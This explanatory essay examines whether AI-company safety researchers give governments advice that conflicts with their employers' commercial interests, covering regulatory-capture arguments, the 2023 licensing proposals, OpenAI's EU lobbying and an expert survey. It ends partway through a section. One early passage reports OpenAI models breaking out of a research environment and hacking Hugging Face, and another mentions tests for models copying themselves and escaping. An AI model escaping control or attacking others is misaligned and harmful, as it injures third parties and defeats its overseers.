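# Do safety researchers at AI companies give governments advice that conflicts with their employers' commercial interests?

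## The two claims and how to tell them apart

Safety researchers at AI companies are technical or policy employees whose job is to find or reduce the risks of the systems their employers build. Many of them work for frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Governments that want to regulate those models need expert advice, and many of the experts work for the firms that would be regulated.

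Some people think safety researchers want stricter rules than their companies do, and so give governments advice that conflicts with their employers' commercial interests. Others think large companies welcome strict rules because they keep rivals out, and that safety researchers supply the justification.

### Why governments ask company staff

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 review of the evidence on AI risks, lists what developers know and outsiders mostly do not: what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development, and how the model did on internal tests. The leading companies also have internal models more capable than any the public can use. Outsiders cannot easily reproduce the evidence, because training a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If costs keep growing at their recent rate of about 3.5 times a year,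 the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

AI companies also hold the records of incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI later announced that it had paused parts of its training for two weeks, and that an unreleased model called Astra posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under OpenAI's own safety framework. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’*, relied on OpenAI's account for all of this, and probably no one else could have supplied the information about Astra.

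Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest case. Once a product is on the market, officials can learn about it from users, academics and competitors, regardless of what the developer discloses. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem that regulators face before then. To show that a law covers a company, they need to know how much computing power it used and what its models can do, but they cannot compel the company to tell them until they have shown that the law covers it. New York has tried to solve this by requiring large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a state office before they develop or deploy a frontier model there. California's SB 53, a law on safety plans and incident reports, has no such requirement.

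Governments obtain confidential information from companies in other industries. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) gives the examples of drug companies, which must let inspectors into their plants, and tax authorities, which can demand a firm's books. In those fields, the state's right to information follows from its long-standing decisions about what firms must do. Governments have yet to decide whether and how to regulate AI, so AI companies have a lot of leeway over what they share.

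Hiring more experts into government would only partly help. In *Law Proofing the Future*, an argument against writing special statutes for new technologies, law professor Dickinson (2026) points out that even an agency with good engineers would lack local knowledge of how a firm tunes its systems and weighs its trade-offs. So officials ask the firms' employees, who have that knowledge.

### Two claims and a third possibility

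The stricter-staff claim rests on a difference between the harm AI could do to society and the share of it that the company would bear. Many of the harms would fall on third parties, and a developer that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. Safety researchers see the test results and are not responsible for sales, so they could well want a rule that binds every developer at once, including their own employer. They may also want to protect themselves. Dickinson notes that corporate compliance officers may recommend more than the law requires because they would personally face the consequences of a bad outcome, and safety researchers may have a similar motive. Strict advice that the employer would not like is therefore a sign of disagreement, but its strictness does not show whether it is good advice.

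The moat claim takes its name from an investor's term for a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out, which in this case regulation would create. Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of the argument in an essay that his venture capital firm, a16z, published in June 2023. He borrowed an old comparison with Prohibition. As Fortune (2023) explained it, "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining the country, while "Bootleggers" stood to get rich if it became illegal. In Andreessen's account, the sincere people give cover to the cynical ones, who get the rules they wanted. He counted some safety researchers among the cynics, describing them as "paid to be doomers".

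Others have since made this charge against Anthropic in particular. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote in October 2025 that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means steering regulation toward the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. Yann LeCun, a senior AI scientist then at Meta, criticized the safety work itself. When Anthropic published its findings on a cyberattack carried out largely by AI, he accused companies like Anthropic of using doubtful studies to frighten politicians into rules that would shut out open-source models, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

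The moat claim does not depend on safety researchers being insincere. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that regulatory capture "need not be a corrupt" process. Dickinson gives the example of California's 2018 consumer privacy law. Industry groups lobbied to shape the bill rather than kill it, and the state expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs. Dickinson does not think that anyone acted in bad faith. This milder version of the claim is the one worth testing, and it is also harder to refute, because proof that a safety researcher is sincere would not disprove it.

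People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture tend to have a stake of their own. Andreessen's firm invests in startups, and Meta had released its models for others to build on. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, question the sincerity of some accusations for this reason. They also point out that scholars apply the term to influence in either direction, for or against regulation, so lobbying that defeats a useful safety law would count as capture, as would lobbying for a law that hampers rivals. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, adopt the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's caution that a match between a rule and one group's wishes is not enough to establish capture.

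A third possibility, the selection account, gets less attention. Safety researchers' advice may follow their employer's line, whether strict or loose, because of who works there. Companies hire people who find their approach sensible, and those who come to find it intolerable can resign, so the staff who remain look more contented than the staff who were hired. There is little direct evidence for this account. The closest evidence in Wei and colleagues' interviews is a former congressional staffer's remark that industry can support people "who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs", without needing to pay anyone to change their mind. The staffer was talking about academics, so applying the remark to employees is an inference.

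Employees who own shares also have a plainer motive. Kahn reports that a May 2026 funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion. At that valuation, a 0.001% holding would be worth nearly $10 million. An employee with such a holding gains from whatever raises the company's value, which could be a strict law or no law at all, depending on how the law would affect the business.

### Belief, advice and company position

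Arguments about this question often confuse what a safety researcher believes, what the researcher tells officials, and what the company tells officials. Suppose a researcher privately thinks that nobody should train a very large model without a government licence. When a senator's aide asks for advice, the researcher says that mandatory testing would be a useful start. The employer writes to the committee to oppose the bill. All of this can happen at the same time, and a journalist who learns of only one of the three positions will write a different story depending on which one it is.

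Evidence of beliefs, advice and company positions is also found in different places. Beliefs show up, if at all, in anonymous surveys and in what people do when they have something to lose. Researchers often give advice in private meetings, though some of it appears in open letters and testimony. The company position is what the firm formally tells lawmakers, by letter, testimony or registered stance, and it is the easiest to look up. Even that record may be incomplete, since Wei and colleagues found that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

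A researcher may give advice that is milder than what they believe, out of tact, because of a confidentiality agreement, or because a modest proposal is more likely to succeed. Tran and colleagues use an established distinction between the "issue advocate", who uses evidence to narrow the choice toward a favoured policy, and the "honest broker", who uses it to widen the choice. A safety researcher who sets out several options, with the weaknesses of each, has not necessarily disagreed with the employer, even if one of the options would cost the firm a great deal.

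Here, a divergence is a difference between what safety staff advise and either their company's position or its commercial interest. The advice can be stricter or looser, and the difference can be large or small. A researcher who wants a one-day reporting deadline when the company wants three days has diverged only slightly.

The phrase "the lab's view" hides these differences, because people in quite different jobs speak for a developer. Lobbying staff, whose departments are usually called "global affairs" or "public policy", write the formal submissions. OpenAI's March 2025 letter to the White House on national AI policy, for example, went out under the name of Christopher Lehane, the company's vice president for global affairs. According to Dickinson, its recommendations included a ban on the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor.

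The people legislators see from AI companies are mostly executives. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The company witnesses were mostly chief executives and other senior officers, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. People who could describe such companies from the inside without speaking for them, such as former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, testified in a separate session titled "Insiders' Perspectives", after they had left.

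Some people hold more than one of these roles, which makes their statements harder to attribute. Sacks's remark about fear-mongering was a reply to a social media post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who also works on its policy. Sacks read the post as company strategy, but someone else might read it as Clark's own opinion, and the fact that it appeared on social media doesn't show which it was.

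### What counts as a commercial interest

A company's commercial interests go beyond avoiding regulation. Wei and colleagues' interviewees said companies want a good reputation, a low regulatory burden, the freedom to deploy, and rules that do not change every few months. One suggested that a large company may want its existing practices written into law, so that its competitors have to catch up while it spends nothing more. Legal exposure and hiring matter too, because courts have not yet settled who pays when an AI system does harm, and a developer that fights every safety bill may struggle to recruit people who care about safety.

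A single bill can serve some of these interests and harm others. For example, a rule that every large model must pass an outside test before release slows the company down. The test report might help a plaintiff in court, or it might help the company defend itself. It may also reassure customers. If the company already runs such tests, the rule removes the advantage of any rival that skips them. Whether the company gains overall depends on the size of these effects, which its own executives may be guessing at.

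Warnings about AI's dangers also have mixed commercial effects. According to the moat claim, frightening the public helps a leading developer's business. But in August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings had helped turn the public against AI and increased local opposition to data centres, which the whole industry needs. Amodei replied that the cause was a crisis of trust, and that warnings from people like him were not the main reason for it.

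Describing advice as "against the company's interest" isn't very informative unless the description specifies which interest. For example, a researcher who recommends mandatory testing may be giving advice that would delay the company's launches but strengthen its position against rivals.

### What each account predicts

The two accounts differ most clearly over particular bills. In the table below, a strict bill imposes licensing (no training or release without the government's prior permission) or heavy liability. A light bill is a transparency law, which requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents but not to get permission.

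| | Stricter-staff claim | Moat claim | Selection account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supports a strict bill? | Safety researchers, against their companies | Large developers and their safety researchers, against small rivals | Safety researchers whose employer supports it |
| Who supports a light bill? | Often both, though safety researchers find it too weak | Large developers, if it copies what they already do | Safety researchers whose employer supports it |
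| Do staff break with the firm in public? | Yes, to ask for more | Seldom, having little to disagree about | Seldom, since dissenters tend to leave |
| Does the firm back rules that spare small competitors? | Possibly; the claim concerns staff | No, since that would let rivals in | No prediction |

Strict bills are more useful than lenient ones for telling the two claims apart. A company might support a lenient bill because it wants safer AI, because it already complies, or because it hopes to prevent a stricter law, and outsiders can't tell which reason applies.

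The quarrel between Sacks and Amodei centres on how regulation affects small competitors. In August 2026 Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier developers and favour smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has backed exempt companies below some level of revenue or training spending. If so, that counts against the simple form of the moat claim but does not refute it, because the rival that worries a leading developer may be just above the threshold, and the developer loses little by exempting firms too small to compete with it.

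### Costly and cheap evidence

Andreessen's essay offers good advice for testing his own claim: "watch their actions, not their words". Almost anyone at an AI company can say without risk that the technology needs sensible regulation, and people with quite different motives will say it. Employees who sign a letter for a bill that their employer is fighting, as some did over California's SB 1047 in 2024, risk losing a promotion or their job.

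A statement is better evidence of sincerity when making it could hurt the researcher, as some invented numbers show. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a given safety researcher really wants stricter rules, and otherwise they just say what is convenient. If 90% of sincere researchers and 60% of insincere ones would express concern in an interview, hearing that concern raises the probability of sincerity only to 60%. Now suppose that 20% of sincere researchers and 1% of insincere ones would sign a statement opposing their employer. A signature then raises the probability from 50% to about 95%. Not signing lowers it only to about 45%, because most sincere researchers wouldn't sign either. A short list of signatures is therefore good evidence that the signers are sincere, but only weak evidence that everyone else is not.

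The same reasoning applies to companies. A company risks little when its chief executive calls for regulation in general. It risks more when it endorses a particular bill with penalties it might have to pay, or when it declines to ask for amendments that would weaken the bill.

How much a researcher risks by speaking out depends on the circumstances, and outsiders often have to guess at these. An employee whose managers tolerate dissent, or who could find another job within a week, risks less than one on a work visa. Signing with several hundred others is safer than signing alone, and signing anonymously is safer still. Former employees have no job to lose, though they may still own shares in the company.

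## The 2023 proposals to license AI developers

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a federal agency that would license the most powerful AI models. Companies rarely ask for a regulator that could shut them down, and people who think AI firms want regulation to keep out competitors have cited the request as evidence ever since. In July researchers including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft published a paper that discussed licensing at length.

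### What Altman asked for

Altman made his most specific proposals when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what rules they would make as "queen or king for a day". According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the licences of companies that broke the rules. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, including a test of whether they could copy themselves and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts would audit the results. When Senator Lindsey Graham remarked that losing a licence could put a company out of business, Altman agreed that the agency should have that power.

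Altman was more cautious in writing. His *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) suggested that the government consider licensing or registration for models above a certain capability threshold. Registration is a much lighter burden than licensing, since a company only has to tell the government about the model.

Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for much more capable future systems, and that existing models, including those OpenAI was then selling, did not need them. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models should need a licence, Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power that went into a model, though he would prefer a list of dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He said "the regulatory pressure should be on us, it should be on Google", and proposed lighter rules for start-ups,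 independent researchers and open-source projects.

Altman opposed an open letter's call for an immediate six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. About 27,000 people had signed the letter by then. He said that tests and audits mattered more than a fixed waiting period. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, so by his own account a pause would have done the company little harm.

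The idea of licensing also came from outside industry. At the same hearing, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, called for a safety review before any wide release, modelled on how the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. But Christina Montgomery of IBM said at first that no new agency was needed and that the law should regulate particular uses of AI. She softened this position later, when Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialist body.

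Several people at the hearing raised the moat problem. Marcus warned that an agency might only appear to act while its rules "keep out the little players". Senator Josh Hawley said that regulated industries usually end up controlling their regulators, and that he would rather let injured people sue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, doubted that a new agency could keep up with the companies' scientists unless it had scientists of its own. Kennedy had earlier asked whether Altman, whose company the agency would regulate, would be qualified to run it. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

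Blumenthal told reporters after the hearing that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs". Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* argued that the licensing plan was not ready. The hearing was the first of six that Leach studied. Across the six, 21 witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony.

### The July paper

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out a fuller scheme. Most of its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and similar institutions. Four listed OpenAI among their affiliations, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI, the research arm of a smaller developer. According to a note on the first page, each author did not necessarily agree with every claim, and their employers had not endorsed the paper. OpenAI nevertheless posted the paper among its own publications on 6 July 2023.

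The paper argued that voluntary measures would probably not be enough for the most advanced models. It proposed that governments first develop safety standards with outside experts, and then obtain the information needed to apply them through mandatory disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers. To make companies comply, a regulator might publish the names of offenders, fine them or require licences. The standards would cover assessing a model's dangerous abilities, letting outsiders test it, matching the conditions of release to the risk, and watching for new problems afterwards. Under the proposal, a developer that could not reduce a model's severe risks should not release the model and should consider deleting it.

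Anderljung and colleagues distinguished two kinds of licence. A deployment licence, like the approval of a new drug, would require a company to show that a finished model met the standards before releasing it widely. A development licence would be needed before training, and might require a written risk assessment and protection against theft. The group saw a case for development licences because someone could steal a model before release, and a company might use one internally without ever selling it.

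*Frontier AI Regulation* supported licensing only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker rules looked inadequate. It cautioned that licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive. The paper's summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Anderljung worked, was similarly cautious, describing a regime that "may even include licensing requirements".

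An appendix to "Frontier AI Regulation" suggested one possible rule for which models to cover, which was to include any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations). That is about five times the number that outside researchers estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4. One reason given for measuring computing power was that it is expensive, so a developer that crossed the threshold could probably afford to comply. "Frontier AI Regulation" also proposed subsidies for smaller organisations. It warned that its own scheme could lead to regulatory capture and concentrate power in the companies that held licences.

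The advice that OpenAI staff co-wrote in the paper was slightly less strict on licensing than the company's position. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told senators that he would create a licensing agency, while the paper treated licensing as one option that might become necessary.

Google is a better example of a divergence. In a June 2023 filing to the US Commerce Department, the company said it preferred that existing regulators oversee AI in their own sectors, with technical help from a central standards agency, and argued against a "Department of AI". Weeks later, two Google DeepMind employees were among the co-authors of a paper that considered giving a regulator power to license models. The difference was small, since the paper took no view on whether the regulator should be a new or an existing agency, and co-authorship did not imply agreement with every line. But it was consistent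 with the claim that staff favor stricter rules than their employers do.

### How a strict rule can favour a large company

The moat argument draws on older work in economics. In 1971 George Stigler, later a Nobel laureate, challenged the assumption that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. Dickinson quotes his conclusion that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A rule that limits entry can be worth a great deal to a few established firms, while each customer loses only a little from it. The firms therefore have more reason to lobby for the rule than customers have to oppose it.

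Stigler's theory does not explain why a firm would want a rule that raises its own costs. Steven Salop and David Scheffman gave a reason in their 1983 article *Raising Rivals' Costs*. A firm can profit from such a rule if its competitors' costs rise more and the market price rises by more than the firm's own cost per unit does. Suppose a rule adds 10 cents to a large firm's cost per unit and $2 to a small firm's. If some small firms leave the market and the price rises by 50 cents, the large firm earns 40 cents more on every unit it sells. The large firm doesn't have to lose money first, as a company does when it sells below cost to ruin its rivals.

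In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen borrowed the comparison of Baptists and bootleggers from the economist Bruce Yandle, who used it to explain how regulations win political support. Yandle's example was the ban on Sunday liquor sales in parts of the United States, which closed the bootleggers' legal competitors for a day. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, so the bootleggers didn't need to persuade anyone that their own motives were good.

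A rule's effects depend heavily on its design. In another hypothetical case, a rule requires every AI developer to spend $10 million a year on audits, paperwork and a compliance team, while an amended version exempts firms with revenue below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Share of revenue spent, no exemption | Share of revenue spent, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
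| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $40 million | 25% | 0% |

Without the exemption, the smallest company may have to close or sell itself to a larger one. The exemption removes the largest company's advantage over the smallest and puts the largest at a slight disadvantage. For the company with $600 million in revenue, the burden relative to its size is still about 17 times the largest company's. A company just below $500 million in revenue also has a reason to stay there, because reaching that threshold would cost it $10 million a year.

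Revenue is an imperfect measure of what an AI start-up can afford, though. A firm with $40 million in sales may have raised $1 billion from investors, so a $10 million bill would hurt but not ruin it. Being delayed or refused a licence could hurt it more. If a licence takes six months to obtain, a start-up with one product has nothing new to sell in the meantime, whereas a large company can live on its existing business. A large company may also have dealt with the agency before and know what its officials want. An exemption removes these problems only for the firms that qualify.

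### The critics and their own interests

Andreessen argued that the chief executives asking for regulation would gain from a cartel of government-approved suppliers, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. In December 2023 his firm, a16z, led a funding round for Mistral, a French company that released models for anyone to download. But TechCrunch had reported in April 2023 that a16z was also among the investors buying shares in OpenAI, which would have become more valuable if regulation had protected it from competitors.

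Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, made a similar charge in an October 2023 interview with the *Australian Financial Review*. He said that some large technology companies did not want to compete with open-source models, and that lobbyists were using talk of human extinction to argue for laws that would damage those models. He considered burdensome licensing a bad way to make AI safer. Ng ran AI Fund, which creates and finances AI start-ups, so he too had a financial interest, in his case in keeping the costs of entering the market low.

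On social media that month, Yann LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of lobbying to capture the regulation of AI. He predicted that if they succeeded, a few companies would control the technology. Hassabis publicly disagreed. LeCun worked for Meta, which had released its Llama 2 model openly in July. David Sacks later made the same accusation against Anthropic.

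Meta's complaint needs a different explanation from the one in the table, because a company with more than $100 billion in annual revenue would hardly have noticed the cost of compliance. The requirements themselves would have been the problem for Meta. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to be able to withdraw a released model quickly, and suggested not open-sourcing models until doing so appeared sufficiently safe. Meta could not have withdrawn a model that thousands of people had already copied. A rule like this can favour companies that keep their models on their own servers, even if it exempts every small firm.

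These interests don't make the charge false. Andreessen and Ng knew what start-ups can afford, and LeCun was well placed to see how licensing would hurt open release. But in 2023 the best-known accusers all worked for, or had invested in, organisations that licensing might have hurt. They risked little by making the accusation, just as Altman risked little by making his request. Neither the accusation nor the request is strong evidence of what the other side believed.

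### Did the proposals protect small firms?

Altman and the July paper both focused on the largest models, which answers the simplest version of the charge that OpenAI wanted licensing to keep out competitors. A start-up that built an application on someone else's model, or trained a modest model of its own, would not have needed a licence, so a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have been a poor way to burden such firms.

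The answer is weaker over a longer period. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that a fixed threshold covers more models as the technology advances, eventually including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Anderljung and colleagues had the opposite worry, that better algorithms would allow models below the threshold to become dangerous, so they suggested lowering it over time. That would make sense for safety, but it would bring small developers under the rules sooner. A legislature could protect them by raising the threshold instead, but that would leave some capable models uncovered.

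The exemption also doesn't help the rivals that a leading developer fears most, which are trying to build models just as large. Booker asked Altman whether he was worried about so few companies controlling the technology. Altman said he expected many developers but only a few at the leading edge, and saw "benefits and danger" in that. One benefit, he said, was having fewer companies to watch. Both a regulator and a company that expected to be one of the few could sincerely hold this view.

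Another reply is that several of the researchers had argued for government oversight before their employers asked for licences, and some before they worked for an AI company at all. Miles Brundage, one of the OpenAI authors, led a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI that he had begun at Oxford. Yonadav Shavit, who worked on the July paper as a contractor for OpenAI, had published a method in March 2023, while at Harvard, for governments to verify compliance with rules on large training runs. Neither work proposed the licensing agency that Altman described, but both make it hard to believe that these researchers got their views from OpenAI's business plans.

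The milder moat claim is consistent with all of that, since it allows for sincere supporters of regulation. The selection account is also consistent with it, because a company that wants respectable arguments for regulation can hire people who already make them. The authors' careers are good evidence about their own motives, but very weak evidence about why OpenAI was happy to publish their paper.

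### What OpenAI sought in Europe

The European Union was already drafting its AI Act when Congress held hearings. The Act sorts systems by risk, and those classed as "high-risk" require record-keeping, human oversight and a compliance check before sale, among other things. Lawmakers could not agree on how to classify general-purpose models like GPT-3, because the same model can be used for low-risk tasks, such as writing a job advertisement, and high-risk ones, such as helping to reject applicants.

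In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) reported in TIME that the company had worked to weaken the Act while publicly calling for stronger safeguards. He relied on documents that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests. The most important was a white paper that OpenAI sent to EU officials in September 2022, according to International Business Times. The released copy has an EU registration date of 11 May 2023, five days before the Senate hearing. That date makes the contrast between OpenAI's lobbying and its public statements look sharper than it was, because OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before Altman testified and before it launched ChatGPT.

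In the white paper, OpenAI argued that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". A draft clause exempted a general-purpose system if its provider had ruled out high-risk uses in the instructions, unless the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system anyway. OpenAI feared that this exception would deny the exemption to all its general-purpose systems, and pointed out that a company could keep the exemption by not looking for misuse. It proposed to exempt providers that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable steps to prevent it.

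OpenAI also objected to a proposal in the European Parliament to treat many systems that generate realistic text, audio or video as high-risk. It thought a duty to disclose AI-generated content would be enough. It also did not want to repeat the full legal assessment every time it changed a model to make it safer. It said such changes should be exempt unless the company could reasonably expect them to cause harm, and that the company should undo any that turned out badly.

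A safety researcher could make some of these arguments. A rule that rewards a company for not knowing about misuse is a bad safety rule, and a rule that delays a fix can leave users exposed for longer. But all the changes would also have reduced OpenAI's obligations, and a European Commission source told TIME that the company had expressed fear of "overregulation" without saying what good regulation would look like.

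By spring the law was changing in ways OpenAI favored, though not on every point. *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly* (Meyer, 2023) described proposals by the Parliament's lead negotiators that would have required external audits of the company. In April Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the negotiators had dropped the entry that made general-purpose systems high-risk by default. The text that Parliament approved on 14 June created a separate category of "foundation models" with lighter duties, which Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* says OpenAI had encouraged. Microsoft and Google had made similar arguments, so it is impossible to say how much of the change OpenAI caused.

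On 24 May, eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the European law but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

The stricter European drafts would have required assessments and paperwork from every provider of a general-purpose system. Small providers would have found these requirements hardest to afford, yet OpenAI tried to avoid them. On the face of it, this counts against the idea that the company wanted heavy regulation to keep competitors out.

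However, OpenAI was a small firm when it wrote the white paper. The Information, a technology news site, later reported that OpenAI's revenue in 2022 was about $28 million, less than that of the smallest company in the invented example. Google and Microsoft are better evidence, because both had the revenue and legal departments to benefit from a high fixed cost, yet they also lobbied against it. Perhaps they expected the rules to cost more than the protection was worth. The cost of repeating an assessment after every substantial change grows with the number of products and updates, and large companies have many of both.

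OpenAI's proposed wording may still have given it a narrower advantage. The wording would have exempted companies that assessed misuse and took reasonable steps against it, which OpenAI said it already did, describing its practices as industry-leading. Because customers used GPT-3 through OpenAI's servers, the company could review them and cut off abusers, which a developer that published its model for download could not do. If a regulator had used OpenAI's practices as the standard for reasonable steps, open-source competitors would have been at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone at OpenAI intended this. That outcome is close to what one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested as a motive, which was to have existing practices written into law.

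There is also a simpler explanation for why OpenAI acted differently in Washington and Brussels. A licence for future models, from an agency that Congress had not yet created, placed no burden on OpenAI in 2023. The European rules were far advanced and would apply to products it was already selling. A company that wanted a reputation for responsibility and few immediate obligations would have acted as OpenAI did in both places, even if it had no wish to keep out competitors.

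### Licensing after 2023

For a few months, licensing had powerful supporters. Microsoft endorsed it for highly capable models in May 2023, and in September Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law that included a licensing body. Congress never passed a licensing law. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the July paper's example figure of 10^26 operations, but only to decide which developers had to report to the government. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The final European law placed extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models but did not require a licence to train such models.

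By the time Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he had dropped the request. He now wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). Tech Policy Press reported that he called proposals to make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous" for the industry, although in 2023 he had himself proposed tests that a model must pass before release. Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology should set standards for AI, he said, "I don't think we need it."

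This reversal is hard to reconcile with the moat claim. In June 2025 OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $10 billion, the figure for the largest company in the invented example. A licensing plan meant to burden smaller rivals would have been worth more to OpenAI in 2025 than in 2023. Defenders of the claim can answer that the competition had changed. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that a strong rival could appear outside an American licensing agency's reach, and a licence might then have slowed OpenAI more than the competitor it was worried about.

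The reversal also fits poorly with a sincere belief in licensing. Altman had said the licences would be for systems much more capable than GPT-4, and by 2025 such systems were closer. The political mood had changed more than the technology. In 2023, senators wanted to avoid repeating their failure to regulate social media, whereas the 2025 hearing was titled "Winning the AI Race". Altman's position matched his audience's both times, though he may also have changed his mind about what regulation could achieve.

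Two of the OpenAI employees who had worked on the July paper had left the company by then. Jade Leung left in 2023 for the British government's new AI Safety Institute, and Brundage resigned in October 2024 to work on AI policy independently.

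## Studies of what company experts say and how firms influence policy

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI ran a survey on what AI developers should do to keep their systems safe. It closed on 8 May 2023, eight days before Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. About half of the respondents worked for developers, and they answered anonymously, so the survey is useful evidence of what company specialists believed, as distinct from what their companies told lawmakers. Other researchers have since studied how firms influence policy and what they write to regulators.

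### A survey of 51 specialists

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 51 specialists, out of 92 invited. Twenty-five worked at "AGI labs", which included companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks) and others doing similar research, such as Microsoft and Meta. Thirteen worked in academia and 13 in civil society (think tanks and nonprofits).

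Respondents rated 50 statements about what AGI labs should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Thirty statements were compulsory and 20 were optional. The average rating was 1.39, and only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings expressed any disagreement.

Support was highest for assessing risks before deployment (1.90), testing for dangerous capabilities (1.88), having outsiders audit models (1.80), restricting the use of powerful models (1.80), and hiring outsiders to attack a model to find its weaknesses (1.76). It was lowest for notifying other labs before deployment (0.44), avoiding sudden jumps in capability (0.64), letting other labs' researchers examine a model (0.72), notifying people a model would harm (0.89), and notifying a government before deployment (0.90).

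Schuett and colleagues reported that lab employees agreed with the practices more than any other group, with an average rating of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. The difference between lab employees and each of the other groups was statistically significant (Mann-Whitney U test, p < 0.001). The team found no significant differences between the groups on individual statements.

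The survey is good evidence that lab employees supported the practices, but not that they supported them more than academics did. The statistical test treated every rating as a separate observation, although each person supplied dozens of them, so the p-value overstates the evidence. The published scores for individual statements also don't match the overall averages. The mean of the 50 scores is about 1.4 for both groups, and on the 30 compulsory statements academics average about 1.6, compared with 1.4 for lab employees.

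Some of the individual statements are closer to the question of what staff would advise governments:

| AGI labs should... | Lab employees | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report accidents and near misses to governments and other labs | 1.71 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| Pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Register large training runs with a government | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
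| Notify a government before deploying a powerful model | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Publish the results of internal risk assessments | 1.65 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Let other labs' researchers examine models before deployment | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

In Schuett and colleagues' survey, lab employees were less keen than other respondents on pausing and on giving governments advance notice, and keener on publishing their findings and opening their models to other labs. They supported reporting accidents to governments about as much as everyone else. With so few people in each group, chance could explain all these differences. Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents for their reasons, but guessed that some were unsure which government body should register training runs.

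The survey can't show whether safety researchers want stricter laws than their employers do, because it covered company practices rather than laws. A respondent could think that every developer should commission audits and still oppose a law requiring them. The statements were also broad and didn't include costs or deadlines, and Schuett and colleagues suspected that this had increased agreement.

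Many of the statements described things that at least one lab already did, so following them would have required little change from an employer. But Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that any of the labs had a chief risk officer or a board committee on risk. Lab respondents rated these ideas at 1.53 and 1.61, so they seem to have wanted slightly stricter practices than their employers had.

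The respondents were not typical AI company employees, because the team chose people with a record in safety or governance. It also acknowledged a likely bias toward people it knew. Of the 12 lab employees who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind. The survey is more than three years old and predates the main American disputes over frontier AI bills. At the time, supporting a strict practice was less likely to conflict with an employer's lobbying.

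### How firms reach policymakers

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts, including a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and employees of think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. They contacted no one then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

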